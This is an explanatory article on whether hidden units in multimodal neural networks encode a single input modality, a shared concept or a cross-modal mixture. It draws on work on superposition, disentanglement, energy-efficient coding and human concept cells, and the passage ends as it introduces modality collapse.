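# Do single units in multimodal neural networks encode one input modality or a mixture?

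## Units, directions and input modalities

A multimodal neural network takes in more than one kind of input, such as photographs and captions, or video with its soundtrack. Each kind of input that has its own channel into the network is a modality. The network's hidden layers lie between its input and output. Each hidden layer is a list of numbers computed from the layer before it, and each number is a hidden unit, or neuron. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good, but ordinary training does not specify what any single unit should represent. One unit may respond only to sounds, another to dogs in both pictures and sound, and another to doorbells and pictures of dogs, for no obvious reason. People who study a network by inspecting its parts need to know which kind of unit they are looking at, because a unit that responds to one thing is far easier to label and monitor.

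### What a unit computes

A unit multiplies each value in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. In an example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), the previous layer holds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the unit's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit's value is 0.666. Another unit in the same layer has large negative weights and a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero.

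In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the units of interest sit in the feed-forward layers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (a piece of a word, a patch of an image, a short slice of audio) and keeps a vector x for each one. At every token, the feed-forward layer computes

h = f(W_in x + b_in), then y = W_out h + b_out,

and adds y to x. Here f is the activation function, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and b_in and b_out are constants. Each entry of h is one unit. Its row in W_in fixes the pattern that activates it, and its column in W_out fixes what it adds to the token's vector when it is active. Many recent models use a gated version, in which each entry of h is the product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through f.

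The same weights act at every token, so each unit processes both image patches and words. Attention layers also copy information between tokens, so the vector that a feed-forward layer receives for the word "it" may contain information about the image. A unit that is active on a text token may therefore be responding to image information.

### Where the inputs meet

Multimodal networks combine modalities in several ways. Some use a separate encoder for each modality and compare or combine only the encoders' final vectors. CLIP, which is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, works this way, so its image encoder processes words only when they appear in images. *RePercENT* (2026) starts with one pretrained encoder per modality and splits each encoder's output into slots, some for information the modality shares with each of the others and some for information it does not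 share. With M modalities, each modality gets 2(M − 1) slots, or four in a system with three modalities.

A fusion layer joins the encoders' outputs earlier and computes new units from all of them, as in h = f(W_audio x_audio + W_image x_image + b). A unit in this layer is unaffected by sound, or nearly so, only if training drives its row of W_audio to zero or close to it. The third arrangement turns images and sounds into token vectors of the same length as those for words and feeds them all to a single language model, called the backbone. A unit inside a separate encoder can encode only one modality because it receives no other input, whereas in a fusion layer or a backbone, whether a unit encodes one modality or several depends on training.

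### Spread and mixture

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "dog" or "high pitch". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of units. If features 1, 2, … have strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, the layer's activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The set of all weighted combinations of several directions is a subspace. When a feature has a unit to itself, its direction lies along that unit's axis.

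In some layers of a neural network, the coordinate axes have no special meaning. One can apply any invertible linear map to a model's word vectors, undo it in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting axes a privileged basis and usually keep the word "neuron" for them. They add that features do not necessarily line up with a privileged basis.

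The idea that a concept need not have its own unit goes back to the connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local schemes, with one unit per entity, with distributed ones, where each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. They still expected mental images and sentence structures to need different modules, with distributed patterns inside each, an arrangement they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In a multimodal network, that would mean one block of units for pictures and another for text, with many entities sharing units inside each block.

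Their definition combines how many units a variable is spread across with how many variables a unit depends on, though the two can vary independently. In the narrow sense, "distributed" refers only to the first. If no unit depends on more than one variable, the representation is disentangled, or modular.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, score disentanglement and completeness separately. They train a probe, a simple predictor, to recover the underlying variables from the units, and record how much each unit contributes to each prediction. A unit's disentanglement score is 1 − H, where H is the entropy of its contributions across the variables, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if the unit contributes to predicting only one variable and 0 if it contributes equally to all of them. A variable's completeness score applies the same formula to the contributions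 of all units to that variable, and is 1 when only one unit contributes.

A representation can be both distributed and disentangled. As Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement*, an angle stored as one number jumps from 2π back to 0 at the full circle, whereas its sine and cosine vary smoothly. Storing the sine and cosine takes two units, each of which depends only on the angle. A representation can also be entangled without being distributed. If a and v are each 0 or 1, one unit can store v + 2a, which has a different value for each of the four combinations, so that single unit fully encodes both variables.

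The meaning of "disentangled" varies between fields. Carbonneau and colleagues report that most definitions require a disentangled code to be "distributed", meaning that each factor has its own dimensions. In neuroscience, Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, call a representation disentangled if two variables lie along perpendicular directions, whether or not those directions match any neurons. They use "aligned" when the variables are encoded by separate groups of neurons.

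### Two values in two units

Suppose a layer stores an audio value a = 3 and a visual value v = 1. A separate code gives each value its own unit and stores (a, v). A rotated code stores ((a + v)/√2, (a − v)/√2), which is the same point after a 45-degree turn and a flip of one axis. Adding the rotated code's two units and dividing by √2 gives a, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives v. Both values can therefore be recovered exactly from either code, but Eastwood and colleagues' disentanglement score is 1 for the separate code and 0, the lowest possible score, for the rotated one.

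The difference shows up under ablation, which means setting units or directions to zero, or to another fixed value, to see what the network loses. Feucht and Bau describe a case from a network that classifies scenes: removing a single "snow" unit cut its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. In the two-unit example, ablation gives this:

| | Separate code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the two units | 3 and 1 | 2.83 and 1.41 |
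| Decoded, both units intact | a = 3, v = 1 | a = 3, v = 1 |
| Decoded, first unit at zero | a = 0, v = 1 | a = 1, v = −1 |
| Decoded, second unit at zero | a = 3, v = 0 | a = 2, v = 2 |

In the separate code, removing one unit harms only the audio value and removing the other harms only the visual value, which is a double dissociation. In the rotated code, removing either unit harms both values. For example, setting the first unit to zero makes the decoded visual value (v − a)/2, so it changes whenever the sound does.

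The two values can still be separated in the rotated code, though not unit by unit. If we undo the rotation, set a to zero and rotate back, the units hold 0.71 and −0.71, which decode to a = 0 and v = 1, so the visual value is unchanged. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ablate subspaces in this way in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They argue that researchers have confused the claim that single neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's computation is not modular. Ostojic and Fusi make a related distinction between geometry, which rotation does not change, and modularity, which depends on the individual neurons, so the original and rotated codes have the same geometry but differ in modularity.

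With ReLU, the choice of code affects the network's output as well as how an observer interprets its units. If a = 1 and v = 3, the second rotated unit should hold −1.41, but ReLU sets it to zero, and the decoder returns 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. The separate code still recovers both values as long as neither is negative. This is one reason to expect units to separate by modality under some conditions.

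Mixing modalities can also be useful for computation. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* considers a small network that must multiply two inputs, x and y. A natural method uses the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with units that respond to x + y and to x − y. If x measures a sound and y measures brightness, each of these units responds to both modalities, even though the network has enough capacity to represent them separately.

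### Three features in two units

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The essay's example is units in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and one explanation for it is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units, along directions that overlap.

Two units can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, the units can take negative values, and ReLU acts only on the readout. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the units hold (1, 0). Projecting that onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the readout is perfect. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three are, they cancel and the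 units hold (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. The scheme is useful only when features are sparse, meaning they are rarely active at once.

No rotation can give each of the three features its own axis, because a rotation keeps the arrows 120 degrees apart and a plane has only two perpendicular axes. Other invertible linear maps can change the angles, but they still send the case in which all three features are active to zero. Unlike the rotated code in the previous example, this code has no disentangled version in two dimensions.

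A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has units. Each entry, with its activation, is called a latent. For the three arrows, a successful SAE would have three latents, one per arrow. Units are still worth studying, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feed-forward units of language models are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs are.

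### One modality, one concept or a mixture

Consider three units and four inputs, with 1 for a response and 0 for none.

| | Dog photo | Staircase photo | Bark | Doorbell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-modality unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared-concept unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-modal mixture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shared-concept unit responds to dogs by sight and by sound, while the mixture responds to a dog photo and an unrelated sound, a doorbell. Both units have an average response of 0.5 to images and 0.5 to sounds. A survey that records only whether a unit fires for both modalities will classify them together, although only the shared-concept unit has a simple meaning. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the content within each modality and check whether each unit responds most to the same content in both.

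Whether two inputs count as a match depends on what the system has learned. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded a site in one patient's hippocampus that responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient took both buildings for the Sydney Opera, which explained why the site had seemed to encode a mixture. The site also responded to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". A commenter on the LessWrong essay makes the same point about artificial networks, noting that a direction that tracks entropy would rise both when a system warms and when two gases mix, and that a researcher who had never studied thermodynamics would call it polysemantic.

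That recording belongs to the work that made "concept cells" famous. Eight people with epilepsy had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Of 993 recorded units (about two thirds of them multi-units, which pool several cells), 132 responded to at least one picture, and eight of those responded to both a particular individual and the written name. Every stimulus appeared on a screen, so these units responded to both photographs and text, both of which are visual. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) added spoken names and found neurons that responded to the same person through both sight and hearing. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. In *Episodic memory consolidation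 by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, of which 86 also responded to its written name.

None of this establishes that there is one cell per concept. A test session in the 2005 study used about 90 images, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues reasoned that because they found an effective picture so quickly, each cell probably responds to more than one class of images. A concept cell may therefore respond to a mixture of concepts, some of which were not tested. In a passage marked as personal opinion, Feucht finds it a little odd to liken units in CLIP to such cells, and notes that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has since come to doubt this line of work.

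Neuroscientists call the mixed case mixed selectivity, which Ostojic and Fusi define as the property of neurons that respond to combinations of sensory or behavioural variables. The idea drew wide attention around 2013, with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task, because some mixtures turned out to make a population of neurons more useful to the cells that receive its output. For example, let a (sound) and v (picture) each be 0 or 1, and suppose a later unit must detect when they differ. No threshold on a weighted sum of a and v can do that, because if either one alone is enough to cross the threshold, both together cross it too. If another unit holds the product av, the later unit can use the sum a + v − 2av, which is 1 when a and v differ and 0 otherwise. The rotated code's units, a + v and a − v, would not help, because they are only weighted sums of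 the same two values.

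## When separate units cost a network less than mixed ones

A unit that holds the product of a sound value and a picture value is useful when the task depends on how the two combine. Many layers only have to pass both values on, and the separate and rotated codes do that equally well. Which code training produces then depends on the resources each one requires.

### Why a linear network has no special axes

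As with word vectors, one can rotate a hidden layer that has no activation function and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing any output. Penalizing the length of the activation vector or the sum of the squared weights does not favor any particular rotation, because rotating changes neither. Every rotation of a good solution is therefore equally good, and nearly all of them mix the inputs in every unit.

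The data alone cannot determine the answer either. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for unsupervised learning, where the learner sees observations but never the variables behind them. If two or more independent variables z generate the data, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. For two Gaussian variables of equal variance, f can be a 45-degree rotation. For two uniform variables, f can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and convert back. A generator that starts from z and one that starts from f(z) produce identical data, but a code that is disentangled relative to z is entangled relative to f(z), and vice versa.

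The proof covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that rules out most of the alternatives. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says that explicit or implicit supervision can help select a disentangled solution, as can an inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency of the model or training method towards some solutions. The biases that Locatello and colleagues tested were unreliable. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets, and the random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

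A fusion layer has an advantage over the learner in the theorem because sound and pictures enter it through different weights, so the source of each value is identifiable. But a linear fusion layer can still mix the two without penalty.

### What singles out the axes

Activation functions remove most of this freedom. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the only symmetries left with ReLU or its smooth relatives GELU and SiLU are reordering the units and, for ReLU, rescaling them. LayerNorm, which standardises each token's vector in many transformers, also breaks the rotation symmetry.

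*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether trained representations align with the directions along which the activation function acts. Bird trained small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, on images of digits and small photographs. Their activation functions acted along chosen directions instead of the units' own axes, and one layer had 24 units and 48 such directions. Bird swept a narrow cone through the planes between pairs of chosen directions and measured the share of activation vectors inside it. After training, the share peaked at the chosen directions and not at the unit axes, so the unit axes seem to be special only because activation functions usually act along them. This does not show that each unit encodes one variable, since a cluster of activations around an axis need not correspond to a single meaningful variable.

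ReLU keeps a unit's activity non-negative, so a unit that encodes a value that can fall below zero needs a constant offset, or bias, to lift it. A larger bias means more activity. If training also penalises energy, meaning the average squared activity, some rotations of the axes incur a larger penalty than others. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, trained networks with one hidden layer on rotated mixtures of six independent variables. Each unit came to encode a single variable only when training combined non-negativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty. Penalising the plain sum of activity, which favours sparse codes, did not separate the variables.

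Requiring responses to be non-negative can even determine what each unit responds to. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) prove in *Convex Efficient Coding* that if the units' responses are different enough from one another, every rotation that does more than reorder the units makes some response negative. All the optimal networks therefore contain the same units, though possibly in a different order. In one of their examples, two units respond to neighbouring ranges of a single variable. When the ranges are far enough apart, the responses are fixed, but when they overlap too much, a rotation yields two different units that are also optimal.

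### The price of a bias

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, work out when the separate code is the cheapest. Their model is an autoencoder with one hidden layer, no activation function, and a rule that no unit may be negative. It takes in a vector s of sources, the underlying variables. Here there are two, one for sound and one for the picture. The model computes

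z = W_in s + b_in, then s = W_out z + b_out, with z ≥ 0.

The reconstruction has to be exact. Among all the codes that manage it, the optimal one minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

where ⟨ ⟩ means an average over the data, so the cost is the average squared activity plus λ times the squared weights.

The weight penalty is the same for the separate and rotated codes. Each source j adds a vector u_j to the hidden activity for each increase of 1 in its value. If the lengths of these vectors are fixed, the penalty on the input weights is Σ|u_j|² whichever way the vectors point. The penalty on the output weights is at least Σ1/|u_j|², and it reaches that minimum when the vectors are perpendicular, as they are in both codes. The weight penalty also stops the activity from shrinking towards zero, since very weak activity would need very large output weights.

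That leaves the activity. Compare a mixed unit,

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b,

with two units that split its job,

z′ = w₁s₁ + b′ and z″ = w₂s₂ + b″.

If the sources average zero and are uncorrelated, the w terms contribute the same energy either way, so the mixed unit uses less energy exactly when b² < b′² + b″². Each bias must cancel the lowest value its unit would otherwise reach. If both sources can reach their lowest values at the same time, the mixed unit needs b = b′ + b″, and (b′ + b″)² is more than b′² + b″². Otherwise b can be smaller, and the mixed unit may use less energy.

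Let each source be 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common and all weights equal to 1. The mixed unit needs a bias of 2 and the separate units need 1 each, so the squared biases total 4 for the mixed unit and 2 for the separate pair. The mixed unit takes the values 0, 2, 2 and 4, so its total energy, the average of the squared values, is 6. The separate pair's total energy is 4. One mixed unit cannot encode both sources' values, but the comparison also holds for complete codes. In the rotated code, each of the two units needs a bias of √2, and their total energy is also 6.

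### The general condition

The main theorem covers any finite dataset, with or without correlations. Subtract each source's average to get s̄, and flip signs where necessary so that no source's lowest value is further from zero than its highest. In the cheapest code, every unit depends on at most one source if and only if

(min w·s̄)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k ⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s̄_j)²

for every choice of weights w that mixes at least two sources. The first term is the mixed unit's squared bias, and the second is the energy that correlation adds to the unit or takes away. On the right are the squared biases of the separate units that could replace it.

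Now suppose that a dataset contains sounds without pictures, pictures without sounds, and examples with neither, equally often, but never both together. With 1 for present and −1 for absent, each source averages −1/3. Centring the data and testing w = (−1, −1) gives:

| | Neither | Sound only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, centred | −2/3 | 4/3 | −2/3 |
| Picture, centred | −2/3 | −2/3 | 4/3 |
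| Mixed unit, bias 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound unit, bias 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Picture unit, bias 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The average product of the two centred sources is (4/9 − 8/9 − 8/9)/3 = −4/9. The left side of the inequality is (−2/3)² + 2(−4/9) = −4/9, and the right side is 4/9 + 4/9 = 8/9. The inequality fails, so the optimal code mixes the two sources.

The mixed unit in the table is active only when both inputs are absent. Its energy is 4/3, against 8/3 for the separate pair. It is this low because sound and picture never occur together, and that combination would have pushed the unit's activity lowest. The mixed unit responds identically to a sound and to a picture, so it cannot replace the pair, but it can take over part of the encoding. Moving a small share t of the squared encoding length from the pair to the mixed unit lowers the activity energy by 4t/3 and raises the weight energy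 only in proportion to t². For small enough t, the decrease exceeds the increase whatever the value of λ, so λ does not appear in the condition.

The mixed unit's advantage also depends on how often each combination occurs. It disappears if "neither" makes up half the examples or more, because the mixed unit is then active at least as often as the other two combined.

The condition can also be stated geometrically, using two shapes. The first is the tightest convex outline around the centred data. The second is the set of points y for which yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, usually an ellipse, where the matrix F has (min s̄_j)² on its diagonal and −⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ elsewhere. The units separate if and only if the ellipse lies inside the outline. For the four equally common combinations, the outline is a square and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 that just fits inside it. For the dataset with no joint examples,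 the outline is a triangle, every entry of F is 4/9, and the ellipse flattens into a line segment from (−2/3, −2/3) to (2/3, 2/3). The triangle's long side crosses this segment at (1/3, 1/3), so part of the segment lies outside the triangle and the units do not separate.

If the data include all the extreme corners for each pair of sources, the inequality always holds and the units separate, however strongly the sources are correlated. The corners don't have to be complete, though. A circle inside a square does not reach into its corners, so the inequality can still hold when a small piece of a corner is missing from the data.

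### Range instead of independence

Whittington and colleagues had proved an earlier version for sources that are statistically independent. If each has variance σ² and ranges from −a to a, and M_jk is the weight of source k in unit j, a non-negative linear code with total variance C has a minimum energy of

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk||M_jl|.

The second part is zero only if no unit has two non-zero weights, so the code with separate units has the lowest penalty. Independence matters here because it allows all the sources to be at their lowest values at once. Dorrell and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. Sounds and pictures in ordinary video are far from independent, since barks usually come with dogs, but their ranges can still be independent if every combination of extreme values occurs somewhere.

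Grid cells are neurons that fire at a regular lattice of positions as an animal moves about. In one experiment, rewards were more likely in some places than in others, but every combination of position and reward could occur, and the cells kept a purely spatial code. In another, the rewards had fixed locations, and the cells' firing patterns shifted towards them. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report both their own position and their displacement from a reward. The networks used separate units for position and reward as long as some training rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed the two only when the rewards were in fixed places in every room.

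### Tests in small networks

Dorrell and colleagues generated many datasets, computed the linear autoencoder's best code for each, and measured how far the most mixed unit's weights pointed away from the nearest source axis. The inequality correctly predicted which datasets gave fully separate units, but a measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not. In one dataset, deleting one data point switched the best code from separate to mixed.

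In nonlinear networks a unit can depend on a source in complicated ways, so they used a score called conditional InfoM. For each unit and source, it subtracts the information the unit carries about all the other sources from the information it carries about all the sources together, which leaves the information about that source alone. Without this step, a unit that encodes only sound would also appear to encode pictures whenever the two are correlated. The final score is each unit's largest value divided by the sum of its values, averaged over units and rescaled to run from 0 (even mixing) to 1 (one source per unit). With two sources, a layer whose units all have values of 0.9 and 0.1 scores (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8.

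The simplest task used images of 81 pixels with one pixel on. A network with 25 hidden ReLU units had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). With penalties on activity and weights, the hidden layer split into "what" units and "where" units. Without the constraints, the units mixed. Dorrell and colleagues then changed the data in three ways:

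| Change to the data | Do all the corners survive? | Effect on the units |
|---|---|---|
| Remove combinations from one corner | No | One missing point is harmless, more cause mixing |
| Remove combinations along the diagonals, from the middle outwards | Almost | Little mixing, even when whole diagonals are gone |
| Repeat combinations along the diagonal, which adds correlation | Yes | Less mixing than corner removal for the same statistical dependence |

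The same contrast appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder with three sources and a six-unit bottleneck, and in an autoencoder trained on 12,288 images that varied in six properties. The image autoencoder restricted each of its 12 units to ten possible values and used strong weight decay, so its constraints are similar but not identical to those in the theory.

Recurrent networks, which feed their hidden state back into themselves, tested the theory harder because their sources change over time. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two cosine waves. When one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other, the units mixed the waves. For example, cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1 or 1, so the two corners where cos 2t is −1 never occur. When the frequency ratio was irrational, the waves came arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the units separated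 them. Fractional ratios such as 3/2 also gave separate units, though the proof covers only some of these cases. ReLU networks followed the same pattern. In a further test, ReLU networks learned to imitate small, randomly initialised networks whose hidden values the experimenters controlled. Removing corners broke the separation, making them rarer broke it more slowly, and adding correlation while keeping the corners preserved it. Saha and colleagues study recurrent networks with softplus and tanh units, where separation can appear in subspaces instead of single units.

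A layer's depth can also affect whether its units separate the variables. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on linear mixtures of six variables, and every layer separated the variables. When they cubed the inputs, only the later layers did, while the early ones stayed mixed. They attribute this to the early layers having to undo the nonlinearity before the linear theory can apply.

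A unit that encodes a single variable can look mixed if the experimenter hasn't measured that variable. Dorrell and colleagues trained a linear recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but range-independent, and each unit encoded one object. When they analysed the units as if they knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third appeared to mix those two. Similarly, a unit that encodes "kitchen" could look like a mixture of sizzling sounds and pictures of tiles to an experimenter who never measured the type of room.

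### From this model to a large network

Large models do not minimise this energy exactly. Many use weight decay, which corresponds to the weight penalty, but activity penalties are much less common. GELU and SiLU units can output slightly negative values, and gated units can output values of either sign. The theorem also assumes more units than sources, so it does not cover superposition.

The theory requires exact reconstruction, which gives rare examples more influence than they would have in practice. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with four corners, one of which had a probability of only 1 per cent. The units separated when the penalty on errors was strong, but with a weaker penalty the network mixed its units and made an error. A video dataset with only a few examples of some combination of sight and sound may therefore have the same effect on the units as a dataset with none.

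A ReLU network can also avoid the bias by storing a variable x in two units, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and recovering x as their difference. Neuroscientists call this ON–OFF coding. In a correction to their paper, Whittington and colleagues show that it is a counterexample to one of their theorems, which now applies only to codes that are linear in the sources. For two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear code has an energy of 4/3. ON–OFF units for the variables' rotated sum and difference each mix the two variables, but their total energy is only 2/3, the minimum for any non-negative code with the same squared output weights. ON–OFF units for the original variables have the same total energy, because rotation does not change the sum of the variables' squares. The error does not affect Dorrell and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a linear encoder, but it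 means that the case for separate units in ReLU networks rests on experiments.

ON units alone are sometimes more efficient than ON–OFF coding. *Convex Efficient Coding* shows that, for a single variable I that is never negative, the OFF units disappear once the probability that I = 0 exceeds ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩. A feature that is either present or absent meets this condition when it is absent more than half the time, as "dog" is in most collections of images.

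The same paper extends the separation theorem to inputs that are linear mixtures of the sources, x = As. If two columns of A are not perpendicular, the weight penalty favours overlapping codes for those sources. This can make units mix sources they would otherwise separate, or cancel another pressure so that units separate sources they would otherwise mix. In a fusion layer, a source that affects only the sound and one that affects only the picture affect different input coordinates, so their columns are perpendicular. In a backbone, all tokens share one vector space, so the columns may not be perpendicular.

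The full theorem covers only one-dimensional sources, but a modality has many dimensions. For sources with several dimensions, Dorrell and colleagues prove only that range independence is sufficient for separate units, and they give no exact boundary. Treating the whole soundtrack as one source and the whole picture as another is an extrapolation. It requires extreme values of any combination of sound features to occur together with extreme values of any combination of picture features.

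A unit devoted to a single source can still respond to more than one modality. If the network has to reproduce whether a dog is present, and both a bark and a photograph reveal it, then "dog" is one source, and a unit devoted to it will respond to both modalities, as a shared-concept unit. The energy argument counts only against units that combine sources whose extremes can coincide, such as a cross-modal mixture of dog photos and doorbells in a dataset where a dog sometimes appears as the doorbell rings.

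## When several modalities must share too few units

A fusion layer or a backbone may have to represent far more features of images, sounds and words than it has units, a case that the energy theory does not cover. In that case some features must overlap, and which ones do depends largely on how often each feature occurs and which other features it occurs with.

### The toy model of superposition

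Elhage and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial data. Each input x has n features. Feature i is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses x into k numbers, with k smaller than n, and rebuilds it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the same weights read the feature back. Training minimises the average of

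Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, the best solution keeps the k most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the result is the same for dense features, but as the features become sparser, the model stores extra ones along overlapping directions. The least important features start to overlap first.

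The simplest case has two features and one hidden number. The model can drop the second feature and always output its average, or it can store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. As with the three arrows earlier, opposite directions cause errors only when both features are active. Suppose the features are equally important and each is independently active with probability p. Dropping one gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, and storing both gives p²/3, so sharing has the lower loss when p is below 4/7. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 0.16, because sharing now risks errors in the important feature for little gain. Elhage and colleagues' trained models switched abruptly between dropping a feature, sharing a dimension and giving the feature its own.

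Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a related model in which sharing units helps only if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, extreme values. A feature that is either on or off has a kurtosis above 3 if it is on less than about 21 per cent of the time.

### Features that occur together

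Joint occurrence matters as well as sparsity. Suppose each of the two features is active half the time, and compare three ways of storing them in one number. In the last, h = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the model reads back the pair's average for both. The expected losses are:

| The features are active | Drop one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.104 | 0 | 0.167 |
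| Independently | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| Always together | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0.042 |

In the trained models too, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. Features that occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there was not. In the tightest cases, they merged into one. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues stored six features in three dimensions. The features formed two sets of three, and the features in each set were always active together. Training often produced three perpendicular axes, each with a feature from one set at one end and a feature from the other set at the other.

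Overlap between correlated features can even help reconstruction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar autoencoders to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" had similar directions, so the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other. Related words formed clusters when the hidden layer was small or training used weight decay, partly because this arrangement needs smaller weights.

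Correlations also make the groupings repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* compared how independently trained models arranged six classes in two dimensions.

That 2025 paper reports an average similarity of 0.18 between models trained on uncorrelated inputs and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. Two models may therefore contain the same mixture of unrelated features, so finding a unit's counterpart in a second model does not prove that the unit has a single meaning.

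### When features of two modalities rarely meet

Elhage and colleagues did not assign features to modalities, so applying their toy model to sound and pictures is an inference. Suppose a network trains on photographs from one collection and sound clips from another. A picture feature and a sound feature are then never active together, while features within a photograph often are. The toy model implies that, if there are too few units, picture features should overlap with sound features more than with each other, which would produce cross-modal mixtures even though the training data are separate. The energy theory also favoured mixing when sounds and pictures never occurred together, but for a different reason.

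The same reasoning applies to the first layers of a backbone, where each token comes from either an image patch or a piece of text. The reasoning is weaker in later layers, after attention has copied information between tokens. In ordinary video, barks and dogs often occur together, so the toy model implies that they get separate directions when there are enough units. When there are too few, their directions would be close together or merged, and a merged direction would look like a shared concept.

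These predictions are about directions, because the toy model's hidden layer has no activation function. A ReLU unit cannot store two features in opposite directions, since its output is never negative, but a group of ReLU units can still represent more features than it has units. Suppose two units output (1, 0) for a dog photo, (0, 1) for a doorbell and (1, 1) for the printed word "tax". If only one of these occurs at a time, a later layer can identify it, even though each unit responds to two unrelated things. If the doorbell rings while the dog photo is present, the later layer cannot distinguish the pair from "tax", because both produce (1, 1).

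Elhage and colleagues also added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five units. As the features became sparser, the units in the best networks went from encoding one feature each to encoding several, and some networks contained both kinds of unit. However, the ReLU was not useful for this task, and a network with hidden biases could avoid its effect.

Mixing can also occur without a shortage of units. Shi and colleagues describe networks that had enough units for every feature, but random initial weights placed several features on one unit and training left them there. A mixed unit in a large model is therefore not evidence that the model had too few units.

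### From shared units to an ignored input

Multimodal models sometimes come to rely on only some of their input modalities, a failure called modality collapse. Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, attribute this to cross-modal mixtures. They consider models with one encoder per modality, a fusion network that combines the encoders' outputs, and a classifier.

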